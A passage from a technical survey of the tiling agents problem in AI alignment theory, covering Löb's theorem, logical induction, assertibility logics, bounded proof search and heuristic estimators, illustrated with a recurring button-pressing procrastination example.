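Faith in joint argmax is the least realistic of the five assumptions. Suppose the agent values the bus at 0.7 and walking at 0.6, but is unsure which it will choose after a long calculation this evening. It might reasonably value "whatever I choose" at 0.65, and would then prefer to force the bus now. The assumption requires it to value the open choice at 0.7 or more, as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and describe it as almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

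This drawback falls outside the three in the general claim. It does not narrow the agent's goals, and the required estimate may be perfectly accurate. But it removes much of the ignorance that made trust difficult. Agents on a sound descending sequence needed to know only that their successors' plans would be acceptable, not how good they would be.

The limit on rewrites, by contrast, gives up some trust. Suppose the agent presses a green or red button on three occasions, and the game pays $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing otherwise. The agent expects to press red on the other two occasions, whatever it does now. A rewrite that forced one of those presses to be green would gain nothing, because the other would still be red. All five assumptions can hold, and the agent sees no reason to rewrite itself. But it would accept a rewrite that forced both presses to be green, because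 it could then earn $10.

Building a successor with a better logic would change far more than two choices. The parent would also not know most of the acts it was committing its successor to, whereas every rewrite in this formalism specifies the acts it forces. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that leaves its later self alone, and has little bearing on one that builds something smarter than itself.

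Demski and colleagues think the limit could be relaxed considerably but not removed for agents that learn. A rewrite might change infinitely many choices, directly or through an endless chain of further rewrites. An agent can't learn from experience whether such a rewrite was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

### The button as a plan

The button that nobody presses fits the formalism of Demski and colleagues, though they do not discuss it. Let observation n be "it is step n and nobody has pressed the button yet". The agent can press or wait, and utility is 1 if it presses at any step and 0 if it never does.

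UDT 1.1 presses the button, though possibly very late. It adopts a plan that includes a press because any such plan is worth 1, while always waiting is worth 0.

UDT 1.0 evaluates one step at a time. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth the agent's probability that it presses at some other step. The agent presses if this probability is below 1, and the two acts tie if it is exactly 1. An agent that breaks ties by pressing presses at the first step, but one that breaks ties by waiting waits for ever if it is certain at every step that it presses at another.

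This second agent sees no reason to rewrite itself. It could force itself to press at step 1,000, but it values that at 1, the same as waiting. Every expected utility in the chain of inequalities is then 1, so the chain holds trivially.

Whether an agent can have such beliefs depends on the kind of probabilities it uses. If it knows its own estimates as well as its own rule, it is certain, for each step, that it waits at that step. In standard probability theory, if each event in an endless list has probability 0, the probability that at least one of them happens is also 0. The agent would therefore be certain that it never presses. Waiting would then be worth 0, so the agent could not be certain of a press.

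Probabilities over logical sentences need not follow this rule. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the agents were certain that some agent pressed the button, but also certain of each agent that it waited. Demski and colleagues suggest using this system to make their theorem rigorous, because the agent's expectations refer to its own expectations. Doing so could bring back the false belief about the button. Either way, the theorem guarantees only that the agent is content with its plan, which may still fail.

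### Learning instead of omniscience

An agent that learns might come to estimate its later choices well enough without knowing them from the start. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited 2018 result of this kind for agents based on logical induction and credits it to a colleague named Sam. On each turn, the agent picks one of two acts, and its utility is a continuous function of the infinite sequence of acts. For any fixed number of turns, say ten, the agent eventually expects its own choices to do at least as well as any ten-turn list that an efficient program could write out in advance.

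The proof works turn by turn and needs the agent to make good estimates after every possible recent history, of which there are 1,024 for ten turns. If the number of turns kept growing, the agent would always have new estimates to learn and might never reach a time when all of them were good enough. It would then be like a swimmer who could reach a receding island by never stopping, but who stays on the beach for fear of giving up at some stroke. A swimmer who is 99 per cent sure of continuing at each stroke has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 1,000 strokes.

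The result also restricts the agent's goals, because a continuous utility function rules out the goal of pressing a button at some point with no deadline. It covers only rivals whose actions the agent can work out in advance, so it does not apply to a rival of similar ability.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an August 2018 post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, tries to avoid long chains of estimates by looking only one step ahead. Suppose an agent is considering handing control to a rival program. If the agent's next version can work out the rival's next act, that version can copy the act and keep its own way of deciding. The agent then gains nothing by handing over control, and the same argument applies at the next step.

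Diffractor uses the example of a dance to show why copying is needed. An agent that only half remembers the steps may want to rewrite itself into a program that knows them, even in a perfectly fair world. If it could see which movement came next, it could make that movement without rewriting itself.

The argument makes three other assumptions. The first is that the world is fair. The second, which resembles the later assumption of faith in joint argmax, is that the agent gives "whatever I do" the same value as the particular act it ends up taking. The third is that today's estimates, given that the agent takes a certain act, match what it expects to estimate tomorrow. A commenter objected that logical inductors don't have this third property in general, since they never become certain of some true sentences. Diffractor replied that the agent's own act is settled by the next day, but later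 became less confident about the assumption.

The argument also breaks down if the agent sometimes acts at random, because its next version might then fail to take the best act. But such experiments let the agent learn what unusual acts lead to, and without them its estimates for acts it never takes can become nonsense. The proof also relies on exact equalities, which logical inductors satisfy only in the limit, so it does not cover small errors that might add up along a line of agents. Diffractor found it promising that the argument uses only one step of lookahead, but did not show that this keeps the errors from growing. Diffractor also did not know how the agent would behave in the button problem.

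Combining logical induction with UDT is also difficult because an updateless agent acts on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues hope that the agent could still use what it learns by thinking, as it can with ordinary evidence. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them, and pays if it thinks heads is less than 10/11 likely. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them and pays. So it uses evidence unless it gains by ignoring it. Nobody has yet shown how to get this behaviour for conclusions reached by thinking, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation.

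*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated and unsigned follow-up to the third theorem, addresses the assumption of faith. If the agent undervalues its open choice by at most ε, the error passes through the rest of the chain unchanged, so the agent prefers a rewrite by at most ε. In the bus example, ε is 0.05. The follow-up then considers agents that face the same decision repeatedly and learn from the rewards. Under further conditions on the agent and its environment, the agent's average preference for rewriting tends to zero.

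A low average can hide strong wishes to rewrite on particular rounds. If the agent had a wish of strength 1 on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and none on other rounds, the average over the first 1,024 rounds would be about 0.01 and would keep falling. Yet on each round with a wish, the agent would have a strong reason to rewrite itself, and one permanent rewrite could end the line of agents. The follow-up is also still limited to one changed choice. Its version without conditions on how the choices interact requires the agent to keep trying every combination of acts, which is impossible for a decision that comes only once.

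Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the site of the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another. One represents human scientific progress and the other the progress of AI. Since they do not share a set of beliefs, the argument that a later self will use the same estimates no longer applies.

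### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor returned to agents that use proofs. Payor's agents are simple programs offered a chocolate and a choice of successors. The goal is for every program in the line to accept the chocolate. If a program accepts only successors that provably continue the line, it cannot accept its own copy, for the usual Löbian reason.

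Payor changes what the program has to prove. A program is *certified* if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that its theory T proves to be certified. The definition refers to itself, but only inside "T proves", so the diagonal lemma allows it. Suppose a program accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor exactly when T proves that the successor is certified. T can prove from the program's code alone that the program is certified, so the program accepts its copy.

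The program never infers that something is true because T proves it. That inference is needed only to show that the whole line will accept the chocolate. If T is sound, each certificate is correct, so every program in the line does accept it. The designers can draw this conclusion, but the program can't, because T does not prove its own soundness. The program's trust is also fragile, because it rejects a successor that acts on a proof that a proof of certification exists, even though that successor is just as safe if T is sound.

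Each program must accept the chocolate immediately, so the goal is a safety goal. Payor does not consider a completion goal, but the scheme can be adapted to the button. In the adapted scheme, a program is certified if it either presses the button or builds a successor that T proves to be certified. Suppose a program W never presses the button and only builds copies of itself. Then "W is certified" is equivalent to "T proves that W is certified". Henkin asked about this kind of sentence in 1952, and by Löb's theorem T proves it. W and all its copies are therefore certified. T's conclusion is true, because W meets the definition, but none of these programs presses the button.

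## Escapes that change what counts as trust

Payor changed what a program has to prove about its successor. In the licensing argument, the parent can't get from "T proves that b is acceptable" to "b is acceptable". Other proposals suggest that it may not need to take this step, or may be able to take it without a proof.

### A separate test for successors

The simplest proposal splits the decision rule. Ordinary actions still need a proof, but a rewrite of the agent's own program has to pass a different test, such as keeping the same theory and proof requirement. The agent can check this by reading the new program, so it never has to prove that whatever its theory proves is true.

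A separate test for rewrites is a problem because the agent can often choose whether a change counts as a rewrite. If the test is stricter than the rule for other acts, the agent can avoid it by building a second machine, handing it the controls and switching itself off. Only the ordinary rule applies, because the agent has not changed its own code. If the test is more lenient, the agent may install a copy of itself on its own computer but not on an idle one next to it, because installing it there is an ordinary act and needs the proof that Löb's theorem rules out. The agent can get round this by first connecting the idle computer to itself, which is easy to prove harmless, and then rewriting the enlarged agent.

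The designers could close this gap by applying the lenient test to every agent that the parent builds, wherever it runs. This works for a safety goal because, if T is sound, each agent in the line either does something provably safe or builds another agent with the same restriction. But in the button story, the rule now always permits waiting, since that leaves an identical agent in place, so the whole line may wait forever.

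Slepnev's forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* replaces the blanket permission with something the agent can prove. It uses the chocolate game that Payor later used, and gives the programs an oracle for what PA proves. A program wins if it accepts the chocolate and so does every later program in any line it approves.

In a first attempt, program X approves a successor Y if PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins". X approves its own copy, because "if X wins, then X wins" is trivial, but it also approves programs that refuse the chocolate.

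1. If PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins", X approves Y.
2. Approving Y makes X lose, and if X loses, the sentence "if X wins, then Y wins" is true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem PA proves the sentence, and X approves Y.

Slepnev repairs this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it approves a program that refuses, and so on. X now approves Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, neither can Y. X always accepts the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no successor that X approves can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two, and so on for every n. Approving a program that refuses the chocolate no longer justifies itself, because it would make X lose in two steps, while the condition already fails for n = 1.

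X approves copies and modified versions of itself, and every program that PA proves to be a winner. It can do this without determining which successors those programs will approve. A variant that the post credits to Wei approves Y if PA proves that Y accepts the chocolate and approves only programs that X would approve. Slepnev found a program that passes the step-counting test but fails the test in this variant.

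As in Payor's scheme, only the designers have to infer that what the theory proves is true. This has a drawback when a successor uses a stronger theory. Suppose Y accepts the chocolate and approves any program that ZFC proves to be a winner. Someone who trusts ZFC would consider Y safe, but X rejects Y if ZFC is consistent.

1. Suppose X approves Y. Then PA proves that if X can't lose in two steps, neither can Y.
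2. ZFC proves everything that PA proves, and it also proves that PA is sound and therefore that X can't lose. So ZFC proves that Y can't lose in two steps.
3. If ZFC were inconsistent, Y would approve every program, including ones that refuse the chocolate, and would lose in two steps. ZFC has therefore proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Step-counting also works only for safety goals, because a line of programs can wait forever without failing at any particular step. Suppose we adapt the test to the button, so that X approves Y if PA proves "if X leads to a press, so does Y". A program that only waits and builds copies of itself passes its own test, but no program in the line ever presses the button.

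### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, keeps the proof requirement but lets an agent act on a weaker conclusion. Suppose an agent has an assistant that searches for proofs in the agent's own theory. If the assistant reports a proof of φ, the agent can't act on φ until it has checked the proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

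One remedy is to let an agent that proves "φ is provable" do whatever a proof of φ would permit, but this leaves two gaps. The agent might prove "either φ is true or φ is provable" without proving either half. It might also prove that every instance of a general statement is provable, yet be unable to prove the general statement. No consistent theory T that contains PA can always close the second gap. T proves that, for every number n, T can prove "n does not code a contradiction in T", because either n doesn't code one, and a finite check shows this, or it does, and T proves everything. If T could always pass from the provability of every instance to the general statement, it would prove its own consistency.

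Weaver therefore adds a predicate for *assertible* sentences, those with a perfect rational justification. Its main rules are as follows.

- If φ is true, φ is assertible. Weaver calls this *capture*.
- If φ and "if φ, then ψ" are both assertible, so is ψ.
- "Either φ or ψ" is assertible exactly when φ is assertible or ψ is.
- "For all n, φ(n)" is assertible exactly when φ(n) is assertible for every n.

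The theory deliberately omits the rule that if φ is assertible, then φ is true. Its logic is also intuitionistic, so it does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. These restrictions keep the liar sentence from producing a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, capture would make it assertible, contradicting L, so the theory refutes L. If the omitted rule were added, the theory could also prove that L is not assertible, which is L itself, so it would be inconsistent.

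Weaver adds the assertibility predicate and its rules to a theory S that contains PA, along with an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. The enlarged theory can then prove that each line of any of its own proofs is assertible. It therefore proves a single statement that all its theorems are assertible, including those about assertibility. If S is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, nor does it prove that such a sentence is assertible, that its assertibility is assertible, and so on.

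Under Weaver's *box rule*, if φ licenses an act, so does "φ is assertible". An agent that knows only that φ is assertible still can't conclude that φ is true, but it can do everything that φ would have allowed. It can now act on its assistant's report immediately, because whatever the theory proves is assertible. This improves on Fallenstein's theory Tκ, where an agent that consults an identical theorem prover loses a day of its guarantee. The box rule also handles the two cases where the simpler remedy failed.

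### Successors that act for themselves

A successor that only proves theorems is easier to trust than one that acts on them. Weaver notes that a parent could let its successor think but not act, and then use the box rule. For successors that act, Weaver introduces degrees of assertibility. A sentence is assertible to degree 1 if it is assertible, to degree 2 if "it is assertible" is assertible, and so on.

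Suppose a successor acts only if it proves that the act makes its goal G assertible to degree 5. The parent knows that any such conclusion is provable and therefore assertible, so the parent can conclude that G is assertible to degree 6. If parent and successor both need degree 5, the parent can't license the successor. If each successor uses a lower degree than its parent, the line of successors eventually ends, as it does on the ladder of theories.

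Weaver's solution uses unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with an axiom for each i that κᵢ is one more than κᵢ₊₁. Agent i needs a proof that its act makes G assertible to degree κᵢ. It can license its successor because the successor's degree is one lower. All the agents use the same theory, and the line of successors never ends. Any finite number of the axioms about κ can be true together, so adding them all to S causes no contradiction. But no ordinary numbers make them all true, because counting down from an ordinary number must eventually end.

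Weaver writes that the infinite sequences in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper are clever but have "a nonstandard flavor", which is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes fundamentally. Weaver acknowledges that the solution with κ is nonstandard too, and suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large number.

Weaver does not discuss the button, but the licensing argument applies to it directly. Let G be that somebody presses the button.

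1. If agent i waits, agent i+1 either presses or waits.
2. If agent i+1 presses, G is true, and repeated capture makes it assertible to degree κᵢ.
3. If agent i+1 waits, it has a proof that its waiting makes G assertible to degree κᵢ₊₁. What the theory proves is assertible, and by capture so is the fact that agent i+1 waits. So G is assertible to one degree more, which is κᵢ.
4. Agent i therefore has the proof it needs and may wait. The same is true of every other agent, so they can all wait forever.

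A more basic problem is that Weaver assumes the results about the enlarged theory still hold after adding the numbers κ₁, κ₂ and so on. The following argument, which is not in the paper, shows that they can't all hold.

1. For each n, the theory proves that κ₁ is at least n, by using the first n axioms about κ. It also proves that it can do this for every n.
2. Everything the theory proves is assertible, so "κ₁ is at least n" is assertible for every n.
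3. By the rule for general statements, "κ₁ is at least as large as every number" is assertible.
4. But κ₁ would then be at least κ₁ + 1, so a contradiction is assertible. Everything follows from a contradiction, so every sentence is assertible.

The theory now proves that G is assertible to degree κᵢ whatever the agent does, so the decision rule permits every act and the proof requirement no longer protects anyone. The theory can still be consistent, since it can't derive a contradiction from the claim that the contradiction is assertible.

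One might try to block step 1 with the method that rescued the naive sequence of theories, by attaching to each axiom about κ a condition that PA can confirm case by case but not in general. This might stop the decision rule from permitting everything, but the button would still not be pressed, because the button argument uses only one axiom about κ at a time.

### Believing in soundness without proving it

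Rogers argued in a 2021 forum post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, that it is a mistake to demand a proof of soundness at all. A logic is a set of rules for manipulating symbols. Whether its conclusions are true depends on a *semantic map*, which links the symbols to things in the agent's surroundings. For example, a chess program written without castling can follow its own rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about the game.

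No logic can guarantee that its symbols fit the world, so on Rogers's view every reasoner has to believe in its own soundness without a proof, as people do all the time. An agent with such a belief would accept any proof in its logic L, whoever supplied it. It would hold the belief as an uncertain hypothesis, and if experience contradicted it, the agent would revise the logic, the semantic map or the belief itself.

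A commenter objected that this only gives the agent a new logic, consisting of L and the belief that L is sound. The agent could then trust agents that use only L, but not agents that also hold this belief, including itself. If the belief also covers itself, the usual inconsistency returns. Rogers replied that the parent only has to trust its successor's proofs in L, so the successor's other beliefs don't matter. Rogers added that L cannot express the belief, because the belief is about the semantic map, which does not assign a meaning to statements about itself.

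The commenter answered that a stronger logic can describe the semantic map of a weaker one, as Tarski showed, and asked how the new agent's design would differ from the one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. Rogers said that the new agent would reason the same way but would not have to prove its semantic map sound.

Rogers's reply works for one generation. A parent that believes L is sound can license a successor that acts only on proofs in L. But the successor needs the same belief to license a successor of its own. Once it acts on that belief, its choices no longer rest on proofs in L alone, so the parent's belief doesn't cover them. The designers could give the parent a further belief about the successor's belief, and so on, but that recreates the ladder of theories. Whether we call the extra assumptions axioms or beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to everything the agent is prepared to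 act on if a program generates the whole collection and the agent accepts its logical consequences.

An agent can avoid this by treating soundness as an uncertain hypothesis, but it then needs an account of how evidence should change its confidence. Experience is a poor guide for completion goals, because no finite test would expose a false statement like the one about ZF in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theory T–0.

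### Limited proof searches

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but a real agent can only search for proofs up to some limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for such searches.

Let p(k) be any statement about a number k, such as "opening the valve is acceptable for an agent with search limit k". Suppose T proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Critch's theorem states that T then proves p(k) for every k above some value. The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough, because just writing down k takes a number of symbols proportional to log k. If T can describe and check its own proofs reasonably efficiently, f(k) = k is more than enough.

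The proof follows Löb's argument but also limits the number of symbols in each proof. It uses a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g(k) is larger than log k but well below f(k). Each step makes the proofs somewhat longer, but for large k they all stay within f(k) symbols.

An agent with a general argument that its short proofs are reliable could, with a large enough search limit, prove that opening the valve is acceptable, even if opening it would cause an explosion. So limited computing power does not by itself remove the obstacle.

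Critch illustrates the theorem with two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate. For large k, both find the proof and cooperate, though it looks as if each would wait for the other until both searches ran out. Dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whom Critch asked all got this wrong at first. Critch's theorem assumes that the proof system is efficient in certain ways, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates it for a concrete system without those assumptions.

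A weaker kind of trust is still possible. For a single fixed limit k, say a million symbols, T can prove that every sentence with a proof within that limit is true. This proof goes through all the possible proofs one at a time, so it is far longer than a million symbols, and an agent with that limit couldn't find it. There may be shorter proofs, but applying Critch's steps to a single value of k suggests that none is much shorter than k.

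An agent with a large enough limit can therefore license a successor with a much smaller one. That successor can do the same, but the limits keep shrinking until no further successor can be licensed. This resembles the ladder of theories, except that each successor has less computing power instead of fewer axioms, which defeats much of the purpose of building a successor.

### Dropping an assumption of the theorem

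Löb's proof requires that if φ is provable, it is provable that φ is provable. The corresponding principle for knowledge, which philosophers call *positive introspection*, is that if you know something, you know that you know it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief fail for agents that can think about self-referential sentences, because those logics include or imply this principle.

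Ahrenbach proposes two logics and shows that Löb's theorem does not follow from their axioms. In both, whatever an agent knows is true, knowledge implies belief, and an agent never believes both a sentence and its negation. In one, an agent believes φ only if it seems possible to the agent that it knows φ.

But a simpler paradox remains. Both logics keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that agents know whatever the logic proves. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D".

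1. If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know D.
2. This is exactly what D states, so the logic has proved D.
3. The agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows D. This contradicts step 1.

This argument needs only sentences like D, not positive introspection or Löb's theorem, and Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow such sentences. The logics therefore avoid the Löbian obstacle only if they exclude the kind of self-reference that causes it.

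An agent that acts on proofs could not use this escape anyway, because its designers can't leave out positive introspection. If the agent has a proof of φ, it can check the proof and thereby prove that φ is provable. Positive introspection holds for any theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

### Knowing one's truth or one's code

*Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) studies a different trade-off. Under mild assumptions, a true theory can't state both that its theorems are true and exactly which program generates them. Timothy Carlson had proved that a theory can state its own truth and that some program generates its theorems, as long as it doesn't identify the program. Alexander showed that a true theory can instead identify its program if it doesn't state its own truth.

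The licensing argument begins with the parent reading its successor's program. If both use the same theory, the parent learns which program generates its own theorems. If the parent also believes in its own truth, learning this makes some of its beliefs false. A parent that knows its own code can read the successor's program safely, but it lacks the belief in its own truth that would let it trust the successor.

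A parent that ordered an exact copy without looking inside would still have to know something about how the copy makes decisions. In the button story, it would know that each agent presses unless the parent's own theory proves that a later agent will. This knowledge and the parent's belief that its own theory is true are enough for the proof of the procrastination theorem, so the theory is not true.

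Alexander also considers ordered infinite families of theories. Each theory specifies the code of every theory in the family and includes the claim that those below it are true. If the order has no infinite descending chain, all the theories can be true, but an agent that always gives its successor a lower theory will run out of successors, as on the ladder.

Alexander's most surprising result is that all the theories can also be true for some orders that have endless descents. Every theory on such a descent is true and fully trusts the next. This is consistent with the general claim because the procrastination theorem shows that no program can generate such a descent, even though a program may be able to list which theories are below which others. If the agents use a program to choose each successor's theory, their line must therefore end. Alexander proves that these orders exist but does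 not construct one. No such orders exist if the theories' language has a predicate for computable ordinals and the theories include some basic facts about those ordinals.

### Estimates that expect to be right

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a conjecture that nobody has proved. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make this kind of reasoning precise. They define a *heuristic estimator* as a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. The estimator should treat separate facts as independent unless an argument gives a reason not to.

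For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2, and infinitely many altogether. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, but that estimate has to be revised once we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A heuristic estimate can always be revised in this way, so an estimator that trusts itself is not asserting that its conclusions must be true. This might let it avoid Löb's theorem.

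*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal property, *iterated estimation*, that comes close to such trust. An estimator's present estimate should equal its estimate of what it would estimate after receiving more arguments. For example, before any calculation, a reasonable estimate of the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 4.5, the average of the ten digits. A proof would show that the digit is 5. Until the estimator receives that proof, its estimate of its later estimate should also be 4.5, since nothing it has received favours a change in either direction. Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition in the limit, but this one would hold exactly and from the start.

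The property may be too easy to satisfy. An estimator could treat questions about its own estimates as a special case and return its present estimate. It would then agree with its later self, however bad both estimates were. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also study accuracy, which roughly requires errors to average out to zero over a range of problems. In one of their examples, the estimator has to predict the average product of several related random quantities. Computing an accurate estimate of a standard linear form is #P-hard there, even for a small set of simple predictors. An efficient method would therefore also solve a large class of counting problems that researchers believe to be intractable.

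There is also no finished estimator to test. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six basic properties that a good estimator should have, but knew of none with all six.

The button shows why an estimator's agreement with itself is not enough. "Nobody ever presses" is a claim about infinitely many days. If an estimator treats the days as independent and gives each the same small chance of a press, it will be certain that somebody presses eventually, so every agent will wait. An argument that all the agents use the same estimator should lower its estimate. But if the estimate falls enough, the agents will press, and the original estimate will have been right. It is unclear what probability a good estimator should give. Iterated estimation doesn't determine this, because an estimator could satisfy it by giving a later press a 99 per cent chance at every step, even if nobody ever pressed.

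Christiano, Neyman and Xu also define a form of soundness for estimators. A statement is *heuristically implausible* if arguments can push its probability as close to zero as we like and no further arguments can raise it again. An estimator is sound if no true statement is heuristically implausible. This is much weaker than soundness for a theory. If nobody ever presses the button, a sound estimator may still give that outcome only a 1 per cent probability, so agents that wait whenever they are 99 per cent confident of a later press will keep waiting.
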